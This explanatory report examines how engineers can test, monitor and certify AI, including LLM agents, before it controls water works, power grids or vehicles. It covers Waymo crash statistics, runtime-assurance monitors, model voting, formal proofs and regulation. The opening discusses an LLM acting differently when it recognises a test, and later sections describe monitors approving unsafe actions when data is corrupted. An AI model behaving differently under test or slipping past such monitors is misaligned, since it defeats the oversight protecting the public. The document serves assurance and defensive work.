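Statistical testing assumes that a system behaves the same way in service as it did on test. Ordinary software can be designed to break this assumption. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that detected emissions tests and fully controlled emissions only during them. An LLM could break the assumption without anyone intending it. Its training text includes many descriptions of tests, so it may respond differently when a prompt is worded like one.

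A model that recognises a test might be more careful than it would be in service, or it might take a risk because it concludes that the valve isn't real. A longer test wouldn't help in either case, because even three million trials without a failure would give confidence only in how the model acts when it recognises a test.

An AI that can tell it is being tested may behave differently in service, which is mainly a problem for LLM agents. A small model that receives only pressures and flow rates has few clues that it is in a test, though engineers should still check that simulated readings aren't unnaturally smooth. For an agent, they could replay real logs with their original timestamps and maintenance notes, then compare its actions in the test with its actions in early service. A large difference would mean the test results are weak evidence of its reliability.

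### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are the best worked example because their failures are clear, they can be compared with human drivers, and their driving record is now very large. In 2016 that record was still too small. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own in six years. The American traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it did no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

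They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release. Google's project, which became Waymo, has since gathered most of its evidence by carrying passengers. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and it compares their crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions Waymo has published.

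| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

All three differences are well beyond what chance could explain, even the third, which is based on only three observed crashes. The 95% upper limit on the expected number of such crashes is 7.75, which would still be an 87% reduction. Waymo leaves some crashes out of this category until it obtains the police report, but even ten more would leave the total far below 58.

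An outside study by IIHS, a US road safety institute, found broadly similar results. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers removed incidents that a person wouldn't normally report to the police and found 68% fewer crashes than for human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, though over few miles. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't have to publish their mileage.

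Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to reach statistical significance on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in the 271 million miles Waymo has driven, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo does better. With one death, Waymo would need about 435 million miles. The national rate also covers freeways and rural roads, which makes it a poor benchmark for city taxis. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, about 32 times Waymo's total so far.

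The results for injuries have limits too. They exclude freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars also use only pre-mapped urban roads. The human benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a careful, sober driver. The improvement also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48%.

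Waymo also pools data from all of its software versions. A new version would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show on its own that it beats the human rate for such crashes. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so this might take a couple of months at most. To show the same for deaths, each new version would need another 275 million miles, slightly more than all the driverless miles Waymo had reported by June 2026.

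At an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's total mileage comes to about 11 million hours of driving, or 1,240 years. That is enough to show that all its versions together have fewer than about 7 × 10⁻⁷ serious crashes an hour, which is in the SIL 2 range. Real-world evidence can therefore support fairly strict claims when many copies of a system do the same job, but a utility with one treatment plant would need more than a thousand years to collect as much.

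### What simulation and shadow operation contribute

Simulation is the only practical way to test an AI on many rare emergencies. Waymo recreated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which the mileage can't yet provide. But human drivers had caused all of these crashes, so the set had no examples of mistakes that only an AI would make. Testing a grid AI on a replay of past blackouts would leave out such mistakes too.

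Possible errors in the simulator also limit how much doubt simulated tests can remove. If engineers think there is a one-in-100 chance that their model of the water works leaves out something that would make the agent dangerous, a billion simulated decisions won't reduce that chance. To reduce it, they have to compare the simulator with the real plant.

In shadow operation, the AI runs alongside the operators but controls nothing. It receives real readings, including faults and odd combinations that nobody thought to simulate. An LLM is also less likely to recognise this as a test, although an agent might notice that the plant never responds to its commands. A year without a dangerous decision at one site shows only that the agent would make fewer than three a year. The same result at 34 similar sites could show that it meets the SIL 1 limit, if its failures at each site would be independent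 of those at the others.

To count the agent's dangerous decisions, someone has to review the cases where it and the operators disagree. If they disagree on 5% of 200 daily decisions, that means reviewing ten a day to find out who was right, and sometimes the agent will be. Reviewers should also sample the cases where the agent and the operators agree, since both could be wrong. Shadow operation can't show whether the agent would recover from its own mistakes, because its decisions aren't carried out.

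A trial with limited control can fill that gap. The agent might adjust the chlorine dose only within a narrow range, on days when the storage tank is full and staff have hours to correct a mistake. But a clean record would apply only to that range and to days with a full tank, so the utility would need new evidence before letting the agent dose water during a flood.

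## Can safeguards around the AI make up for its errors?

Safeguards can stop most of an AI's dangerous errors if the plant changes slowly, can run without the AI, and has sensors that don't share the AI's faults. A water tank can meet these conditions, but a heavily loaded power grid often doesn't. Having several AI models vote on each decision helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Engineers may find it easier to trust AI to write control software than to run a plant, since they can prove some programs safe before using them.

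The basic idea is older than today's AI. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled the jet up. The system would have done the same whatever had caused the dive.

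### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance puts an AI in the pilot's place. The best-known version, the Simplex architecture, pairs the AI with a simple backup controller and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge:

1. The AI proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts what state the plant would be in by the next check.
3. It works out whether the backup could still keep the plant within its limits from there.
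4. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the backup takes over.

Suppose an AI controls the inlet valve of the water works' storage tank, which overflows at 5 metres. With the valve fully open and nobody drawing water, the level rises 2 cm a minute. The valve takes ten minutes to close, and the level rises another 10 cm while it does. The monitor checks once a minute, and its sensor may read up to 3 cm too low. The AI may therefore keep the valve open only if

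measured level + 2 cm + 10 cm + 3 cm ≤ 5 m,

which means the backup must start closing the valve once the reading passes 4.85 metres. If the monitor waited until the water reached 5 metres, the tank would overflow while the valve closed.

A system can be within the limits but already unable to stay there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed but can't avoid crashing. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) calls it a common error to treat every permitted state as recoverable.

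The tank's lower limit shows why this error is easy to make. Suppose the tank must always hold at least 1 metre of water for firefighting. During a two-hour morning peak, customers use water faster than the fully open valve can supply it, so the level falls 1 cm a minute. The tank loses 1.2 metres over the peak, so it needs to start at 2.2 metres or more. An AI that let the level fall to 1.8 metres overnight wouldn't have broken any limit, but no valve setting could then keep it above 1 metre through the peak. The monitor therefore has to account for demand over the next few hours as well as the current level.

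The main attraction of this design is that engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup, which can be simple, but not the AI. In principle, they can then retrain or replace the AI without repeating that work. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns, however, that this doesn't hold under a widely used way of certifying such systems. Hobbs and colleagues also say that runtime assurance still requires some confidence in the main controller. They advise against it where a simple controller could do the whole job, because the extra parts can fail and give attackers more to target.

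The backup doesn't always have to be simple. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) used checks during operation instead of proving in advance that the backup was safe. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. But the checks must always be right, because neither controller can be trusted by itself.

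### What the monitor needs

A monitor with wrong information can approve a disastrous action. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) presents a monitor for LLM agents and tests it on a small simulated grid. The agent can't operate equipment directly. It sends each proposed action to the monitor, which calculates the resulting power flows and blocks any action that would, for example, overload a line or cut off part of the grid. Instead of a real LLM, Rafy used a program that deliberately proposed unsafe actions, and the monitor blocked all 421 of them.

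As Rafy acknowledges, that perfect score mostly shows that the monitor follows its own rules, because the same grid model also defined which actions were unsafe. When the lines' real limits were 20% lower than in the monitor's records, it accepted 30% of the unsafe actions.

In the city with four power lines, such a monitor would let the AI disconnect a healthy line on a mild day after the storm, because the two remaining lines would each carry 375 MW, below their recorded limit of 400 MW. If their true limit were 320 MW, the disconnection would overload both.

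False data is even more dangerous if the AI and the monitor share it. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) simulated a local grid with many solar installations. When an attacker had corrupted the shared data, a monitor with standard checks for bad data approved 95% of unsafe requests. A monitor that also used independent meters approved only 3.1%. However, it rejected 22% of safe requests, though all of these would have brought the voltage within 1% of its limit.

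The backup also needs enough control over the equipment and enough time. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* requires a backup to have more control than the AI it replaces, because otherwise it can't undo what the AI did. At the water works, a backup that could close only one of two inlet valves might not prevent an overflow. In the blackout example, the backup would have minutes to act at first and then only seconds.

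The plant also needs a safe state to return to. Aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest the backup could fly them in a safe circle. The closest equivalent for a grid is a pattern of power flows that can survive the loss of any one line. After a storm there may be no such pattern unless the utility cuts off some customers. Rafy's monitor responds to a bad proposal by taking no action and alerting a person or another controller. If two lines are already overloaded, taking no action lets the blackout spread.

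Even a verified monitor enforces only the rules that someone wrote. For example, a monitor that accepts any chlorine target between 0.6 and 1.0 milligrams per litre would approve 0.6 even when dirty river water was coming in. A better rule would raise the minimum whenever a separate sensor detected dirtier water, but engineers would have to think of that rule beforehand.

Because of these blind spots, the AI's own error rate still matters. The table shows how often dangerous actions would get through if the monitor missed a fixed share of them.

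| Dangerous proposals a year | Monitor misses 30% | Monitor misses 1% | Monitor misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 22 a year | One every 16 months | One every 14 years |
| 7.3 | 2.2 a year | One every 14 years | One every 137 years |

To meet the SIL 1 limit of one dangerous failure every 11 years, a utility would need a monitor that misses at most about one in 1,000 dangerous actions with the less reliable AI, or one in 100 with the more reliable AI.

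### Can several models outvote a bad answer?

Engineers often install three sensors or computers and follow the majority. Suppose the water works asks three AI models for every decision, and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent and the wrong models always agree with each other, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

Now suppose a tenth of each model's errors are common to all three. On 0.1% of decisions they are all wrong together, and each is wrong separately on another 0.9%. The majority is then wrong with probability

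0.001 + 3 × 0.009² ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%.

A small overlap makes the vote four times worse. The next table shows the same calculation for the 73,000 decisions the water works' agent makes each year.

| Share of errors common to all models | Wrong decisions, one model | Three models | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 730 | 22 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 730 | 91 | 74 |
| 50% | 730 | 370 | 365 |

If the models' errors are independent, adding two more models cuts the number of wrong decisions by a factor of 30. But if the models share a tenth of their errors, the two extra models barely help, and no number of models would bring the total below 73 wrong decisions.

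Real LLMs share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

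Buying AI models from different vendors may not prevent them from making the same errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

These percentages can't be used directly in the table because they don't show how often two models fail on the same question. Chen (2026) measured shared failures more directly in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, using 67 models. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often each pair of models failed together predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3%. Voting can't produce the right answer when every model is wrong. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the 17, so the true overlap may be smaller.

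A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

Asking the same model many times is usually a weaker safeguard than asking different ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 among repeated answers from one model. With correlation ρ, N votes are worth roughly

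N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Even at 0.53, a hundred votes are worth fewer than two independent ones.

Choosing models that differ from one another helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than other equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, wrong answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions.

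The water works could also require all three models to agree, and switch to conventional control if they don't. If the models' errors were independent, a wrong decision would get through once every 14 years. But if a tenth of the errors are shared, 73 wrong decisions a year would still get through, and the models would disagree about five times a day.

A different kind of check would probably help more than another LLM. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends combining different algorithms or types of sensor, since copies of the same one can share design faults. A short program that calculates the tank's level from the flow in and out is unlikely to make the same mistakes as an LLM if it has its own readings.

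### A million steps without an error

Voting can work very well on a suitable task. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and three techniques:

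- **Small steps.** Each call to the model covers one move. The model gets the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position.
- **Voting.** The software keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
- **Discarding suspicious answers.** The software ignores answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because the model is more likely to be confused when it gives them.

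If a model is right with probability p, and the software waits for a lead of k votes, the chance that it picks the right move is at least

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

assuming the votes are independent. Take an error rate of one in 1,000. Without voting, the model would have practically no chance of finishing a million moves without a mistake. A lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

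The system used only a small model from 2025, but it solved the whole puzzle without an error. By the rule of three, this suggests an error rate below about three in a million moves. An agent that managed the chlorine this reliably would make at most about one wrong decision every five years.

The votes were close enough to independent for this to work. When the researchers ran 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, the model never got the same step wrong both times. But a few steps were much harder for it than the rest, for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

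Plant control is much less suited to the method. Each move in the puzzle has one correct answer, so software can count identical votes. For a chlorine target, three models might propose 0.80, 0.82 and 0.85, which could all be acceptable even though no two match. The puzzle also changes only when the system makes a move, whereas weather and customer demand change conditions at a water works, and its sensors can be faulty.

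Meyerson and colleagues also put the winning strategy in every prompt, because they wanted to test whether the model could carry out instructions. They accept that a conventional program can solve the puzzle. If engineers can write down an equally complete strategy for a plant, they could usually program a conventional controller to follow it.

Emergencies are a bigger problem, because voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of responding correctly to a rare fault and otherwise always makes the same mistake. Waiting until one answer leads by three votes lowers that chance to 23%. The million moves in the puzzle were all much alike, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would handle a situation the model usually gets wrong.

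### Proving that control software is safe

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every state a model of the plant allows, including states no test would reach. One common method is to find a boundary between the safe and dangerous states, then prove that the controller never lets the plant cross it. Finding the boundary can be very hard, but checking it is often easier.

AI could therefore search for the boundaries. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) had an LLM propose boundaries, plus a controller where a problem needed one, and checked the proposals with automatic solvers and the proof checker Lean. The system found and verified solutions to 81 of 105 problems.

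In one of these problems, two numbers describe the plant's state, like a position on a map. The state starts within 0.6 units of the centre and must never enter a danger zone that begins about 1.8 units from the centre. The LLM proposed two short formulas as the controller and a circle of radius 1 as the boundary. The system then had to prove that the state moves inward at every point on the circle. None of the solvers managed this within the time limit, so the LLM wrote a proof, which Lean accepted on the third attempt.

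The LLM's unreliability does little harm here. If it proposes a bad controller or a faulty proof, the checker rejects it and the engineers lose some time. Once the controller is running, the plant doesn't need the LLM. This is a promising way to use AI that is very capable but not very reliable.

However, the proof applies to the equations, not the plant. Engineers could prove that the storage tank never overflows if the valve closes in 10 minutes. If rust slows the valve to 20 minutes, the level rises 20 cm during closing instead of 10, and the tank can overflow even though the proof is correct.

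The program on the device may also differ from the one in the proof. According to *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026), existing tools for verifying industrial controllers check an abstract version of the program, in which whole numbers may have no upper limit or a different limit from the device's. Many small controllers store whole numbers in 16 bits, with a maximum of 32,767. If a full tank holds 40,000 litres, such a controller may record the volume as −25,536 and open the valve to add more.

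The requirement can also be wrong. *LEAP* (2026) describes a robot system that defines valid actions in Lean and verifies that each action meets the definition before the robot moves. Writing the definition is the only step that takes judgment, but if the definition leaves out a hazard, the system will accept dangerous actions as valid.

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a case of this in tests of AI-written programs for industrial controllers. One program had to hand a part from one machine to another. It kept the first machine holding the part until the second confirmed receiving it, but the second couldn't receive it until the first let go. The AI had written the same misunderstanding into the properties used to check the program, so the program passed its checks and then got stuck.

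The researchers ran each program in a simulated plant. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of easy cases but only 25% of hard ones, in which separate jobs had to share equipment. Four methods that added verification steps did not consistently improve the results. The main results come from single attempts without tools or feedback, so they probably understate what a newer agent could do by testing and revising its code. But an engineer should still check the requirements separately from the program.

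### Limits, permissions and fallback

Some of the most useful safeguards are simple. A mechanical float valve, like the one in a toilet cistern, could shut the tank's inlet pipe at a set level without any software. Suppose the monitor lets through one dangerous overfilling command every 14 years, and the float valve fails one time in 100. If the two fail independently, an overflow should happen about once in 1,400 years. If whatever defeats the monitor, such as botched maintenance, also disables the float valve one time in ten, an overflow should happen about once in 125 years.

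Restricted permissions, such as Replit's separation of test databases from live ones, prevent some errors completely. An agent at the water works might need to read hundreds of sensors but change only the chlorine target. It should not be able to switch off an alarm or edit the monitor's rules. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, so that a more capable AI doesn't automatically get more power over the equipment.

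Limiting how fast the AI can change a setting can make its mistakes easier to reverse. If the AI may change the chlorine target by at most 0.1 milligrams per litre each hour, it needs two hours to lower the target from 0.8 to 0.6, which gives staff time to test the water by hand. But it would also need two hours to raise the target from 0.8 to 1.0 when dirty water arrived. The utility could allow fast increases and slow decreases, and rely on the separate trip to prevent an overdose.

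If the AI fails or the monitor rejects its action, conventional automation can take over. Sheh and Stanley of NIST include fail-safe operation and graceful degradation among the needs of critical infrastructure in their *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (2026). At the water works, an ordinary chlorine controller with a fixed, slightly cautious target could serve as the backup. Treatment might cost a little more, but the water would stay safe to drink.

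A fallback that rarely runs can also develop hidden faults. If a fault appears every ten years on average, a fallback tested yearly will be out of order about 5% of the time, and one tested monthly only about 0.4%. The utility could test it by running the plant without the AI for a day each month, which would also give operators some practice.

The system also needs a rule for when the backup returns control to the AI. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish systems that return control as soon as the plant is safe from those that wait until a set condition is met. Immediate return could make control switch back and forth between the AI and the backup, repeatedly opening and closing the same valve. For a water works, it would usually be safer to keep the backup in control until someone has found out why it had to take over.

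On a grid, the fallback can make many devices fail together. Suppose the 200 batteries in the earlier example are supplying power when a bad update makes their monitors reject the AI's commands. If every backup responds by switching its battery off, the grid loses 1,000 MW at once. The backups would need to reduce the batteries' output gradually, or at different times.

A fallback also becomes less useful if the utility depends on the AI to run its equipment closer to its limits. The four lines to the city can carry 1,300 MW in total, or 325 MW each. If one fails, the other three would have to carry 433 MW each, which is above their 400 MW limit. An AI that could cut 100 MW of demand within seconds might make the 1,300 MW load acceptable, and the utility could put off building a fifth line. But if the AI failed during a storm, a slower conventional system might not prevent a blackout. To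 keep a working fallback, the utility would have to give up some of the extra capacity that made the AI worth buying.

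## What do regulators and standards require before AI takes control?

Rules that mostly predate modern AI usually require a utility to show that its whole plant will stay safe before it hands control to an AI. Engineering standards offer no accepted way to approve an LLM as a safety function, and most official guidance on AI in control systems is voluntary. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, whose rules for infrastructure start on 2 December 2027, but even that act sets no maximum failure rate.

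### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988, and British nuclear operators need them too. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator checks it for flaws. This approach suits AI fairly well because nobody has yet written a reliable checklist for AI safety.

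Suppose the water works' safety case claims that a dangerous overdose of chlorine will happen less than once in 100 years. The agent proposes 7.3 such overdoses a year, the monitor misses 1% of them, and the trip fails one time in ten. Multiplying these figures gives one overdose every 137 years, which supports the claim. The engineers then need evidence for each figure, and answers to the obvious doubts:

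| Part of the argument | Evidence | Doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes at most 7.3 dangerous proposals a year | Shadow operation and simulated emergencies | Did the tests include a flooded river? |
| The monitor misses at most 1% | Verification of its program, plus tests | Do its rules cover every dangerous dose? |
| The trip fails at most one time in ten | Records of regular tests | Was it tested under realistic conditions? |
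| The three fail independently | Separate sensors, power supplies and software | Could one bad repair disable two of them? |

The last row matters most. If all three rely on one chlorine sensor that reads dangerously low once every 20 years, the claim of one overdose in 100 years is false, however good the other evidence is.

Safety cases can also become paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the Nimrod's safety case contained serious errors and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A utility could make the same mistake with an AI that has run for a few years without an accident.

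*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to driverless cars. The method requires engineers to write down specific doubts about their own safety argument and answer each one.

### How standards treat ordinary software

A pump bearing wears out at an unpredictable time, but engineers can estimate its failure rate from the records of many similar bearings. Software doesn't wear out, but it can have faults from the first day. If a programmer types a chlorine limit of 40 instead of 4.0, the program will fail every time the chlorine level is between those two numbers. Engineers call this a systematic failure, and the only remedy is to change the design or the way people build or use the system.

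IEC 61508 therefore regulates how engineers develop safety software. It recommends methods for specifying, writing, reviewing and testing the program, and the recommendations get stricter as the SIL rises. For example, it highly recommends tests that run every statement in the program at SIL 2, and at SIL 3 it also highly recommends tests that take every branch. If the program stops the pump above a limit and otherwise lets it run, tests that take every branch must include readings on both sides of the limit.

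Following the process gives engineers good reason to expect few faults in the software, if the process works for that kind of software. It doesn't prove that the software meets the failure rate for its safety integrity level (SIL).

### Why learned models fit badly

The process works much less well for learned models. A neural network performs nearly the same calculations for every input, so one test may run almost every line of its program. That would give nearly full coverage but show almost nothing about what the network does in a flood.

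*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Good programming is still necessary, and the paper mentions a case in which a numerical error in the surrounding code caused uncontrolled acceleration. But engineers could check every line of the code that trains a model to control chlorine dosing and still not know what dose it would set.

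The international standards bodies ISO and IEC discuss the problem in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469. It lists several obstacles to checking learned models, which at the water works would look roughly like this:

- **No specification in advance.** The model learns from past doses, so there may be no written rule against which to check its decisions.
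- **Inseparable behaviour.** Engineers can't correct its response to floods without possibly changing its response to dry weather.
- **Limited test coverage.** The possible combinations of flow, temperature and water quality far outnumber any set of tests.
- **Drift.** The river or the plant changes after the tests.

A model that keeps learning in service may also drift from the behaviour engineers tested, giving less weight to rare but critical conditions as it sees more ordinary days. However, ISO/IEC consider safety much easier to demonstrate if a model uses a known scientific relationship, for example to predict a tank's level from the flow in and out.

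Researchers have tried to adapt the safety case to learned models. Developers using AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provide evidence at each stage, from safety requirements and training data through training, testing and installation. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends the method to models that learn by trial and error, like the one that runs ENEOS's distillation tower. The paper stresses that a safety argument about a model means little outside the system and conditions in which the model works.

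### What TR 5469 proposes

ISO/IEC (2024) classify AI by what it does and by how well engineers can verify it. The table lists the six roles, with examples from the waterworks.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make a safety system's decisions automatically | Decides when the trip stops the pump |
| A2 | Works inside a safety system but can't make its decisions | Checks whether the trip's sensor is healthy |
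| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that decides automatically | Writes the trip's program |
| B2 | Helps with development, but the function can't decide automatically | Helps to design a diagnostic display for the trip |
| C | Has no safety role but affects a safety function indirectly | Sets the chlorine target, which affects how often the trip must act |
| D | Can't affect any safety function | Summarises the month's data on a separate computer |

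The other scale has three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I technology. Class II also needs other methods, such as additional testing. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. ISO/IEC expect deep learning models to fall into Class II or III, and an LLM would probably be in Class III.

The scheme offers no solution for Class III technology at any level from A1 to C. That would rule out letting an LLM agent set the chlorine target, even with a separate trip, because the agent affects how often the trip has to act. The utility could instead use a simpler model that engineers can verify, or try to isolate the agent so that it can't affect the trip. Successful isolation would put the agent at level D, where existing standards apply to any kind of AI.

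The scheme also allows systems to keep learning in service only at level D. A controller that updates itself every night, like the heating system described earlier, would therefore not be allowed in any role that affects safety, even indirectly.

The scheme seems too strict for control programs that an LLM writes and a proof checker then verifies, but it is only an example in a January 2024 report that imposes no requirements.

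A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is in development. According to ANSI's *Standardizing AI Risk Assessments for Critical Infrastructure*, the working group, which includes the committee responsible for IEC 61508, is turning the report into normative guidance that developers can claim to follow. Part 1 will contain requirements. Part 3 gives examples, and comments on its draft closed in April 2026. The British standards body BSI describes the series as a guide to the risks of AI and the methods for reducing them.

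Even a finished standard won't bind a utility unless a law, a regulator or a contract adopts it.

### Official advice for control systems

CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and seven partner agencies issued the most direct official advice in December 2025. They write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). They also advise utilities to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to make sure every AI-enabled process can go back to conventional automation or manual operation.

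The guidance includes practical steps towards a safe installation:

1. Ask whether an established, simpler technology would do the job.
2. Test the AI on separate equipment, then on more realistic systems with real control hardware, and only then in the live plant.
3. Set thresholds for performance and safety below which the plant goes back to its non-AI controls.
4. Log the AI's inputs, outputs and decisions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's.
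5. Add the AI's possible failures to the plant's safety procedures and emergency plans.

CISA also wants vendors to tell customers about any signs they find that an AI can give improper advice, and to let operators switch off AI features. This would help small utilities that can't test a model thoroughly themselves.

The guidance, which is voluntary, is much less specific about how reliable an AI should be. CISA's worked example, a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs but no limit on the share of failures the AI may miss. A system could meet both targets and still miss a failure that injures someone. CISA also acknowledges that current AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI may not meet the safety standards infrastructure needs.

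NIST may eventually provide more detail in a critical-infrastructure profile of its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing AI risks. Sheh and Stanley announced the profile in an April 2026 concept note. The profile should help operators turn needs such as deterministic behaviour, explainability and fail-safe operation into requirements for developers and suppliers. It would also cover testing and protection against attacks.

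A requirement for deterministic behaviour could be hard to meet with LLMs, although software can now remove one cause of variation in their outputs. The concept note's examples include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks within tested guardrails, and robots with deterministic fail-safe controllers. It invites industry to submit use cases and identify gaps in existing guidance, and sets no failure rates. ANSI says the profile is still in development.

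### The EU AI Act

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management or operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the rules on AI in infrastructure. Rules for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The delay is partly due to late technical standards. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. Developers who follow such a standard are legally presumed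 to comply with the requirements it covers.

Under the Act, the developer of a high-risk system must:

- manage its risks throughout its life
- use suitable training data
- keep technical documentation and automatic logs
- design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it
- achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and state the accuracy in the instructions.

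Developers of AI for infrastructure assess their own compliance, and no outside body checks the system before it goes on sale. A utility can also take on the developer's legal duties, for example by giving a general-purpose chatbot a safety role in a waterworks.

The Act defines a safety component as a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An AI that decides when to trip the dosing pump clearly qualifies. The agent that sets the chlorine target is harder to classify, since its main job is ordinary control but a bad target could make people ill. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the 2026 deal narrowed the definition, which could exempt some borderline systems.

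The Act covers updates more fully than most guidance does. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a developer can describe planned changes in the original assessment and make them later without a new one. This could allow a controller to learn while in service, as long as the developer could describe in advance what it might learn.

The Act also requires the developer of a high-risk system that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure to report the disruption within two days of becoming aware of it. Utilities mostly have no such duty today. This will make the worst failures more visible, but not the near misses that regulators would need to estimate failure rates.

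The Act is binding but lets developers judge what accuracy is appropriate, while IEC 61508 sets numerical limits but isn't law by itself. A developer could use a SIL from the standard to justify the accuracy it chose under the Act.

### Nuclear power, aviation and the grid

Nuclear regulators start from the plant's existing licence. In the United States, an operator may change a reactor without prior approval only if the change meets several criteria. One is that it doesn't increase the likelihood of an accident or equipment malfunction more than minimally. An operator that can't estimate an AI's failure rate would struggle to show this for any important control, so it would probably need approval first.

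*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators, offers advice but creates no new requirements. It suggests judging a proposed use of AI by the consequences if the AI fails and by how much autonomy it has. It also discusses how the AI fits into existing systems, how people will work with it and how the operator will manage it over its life.

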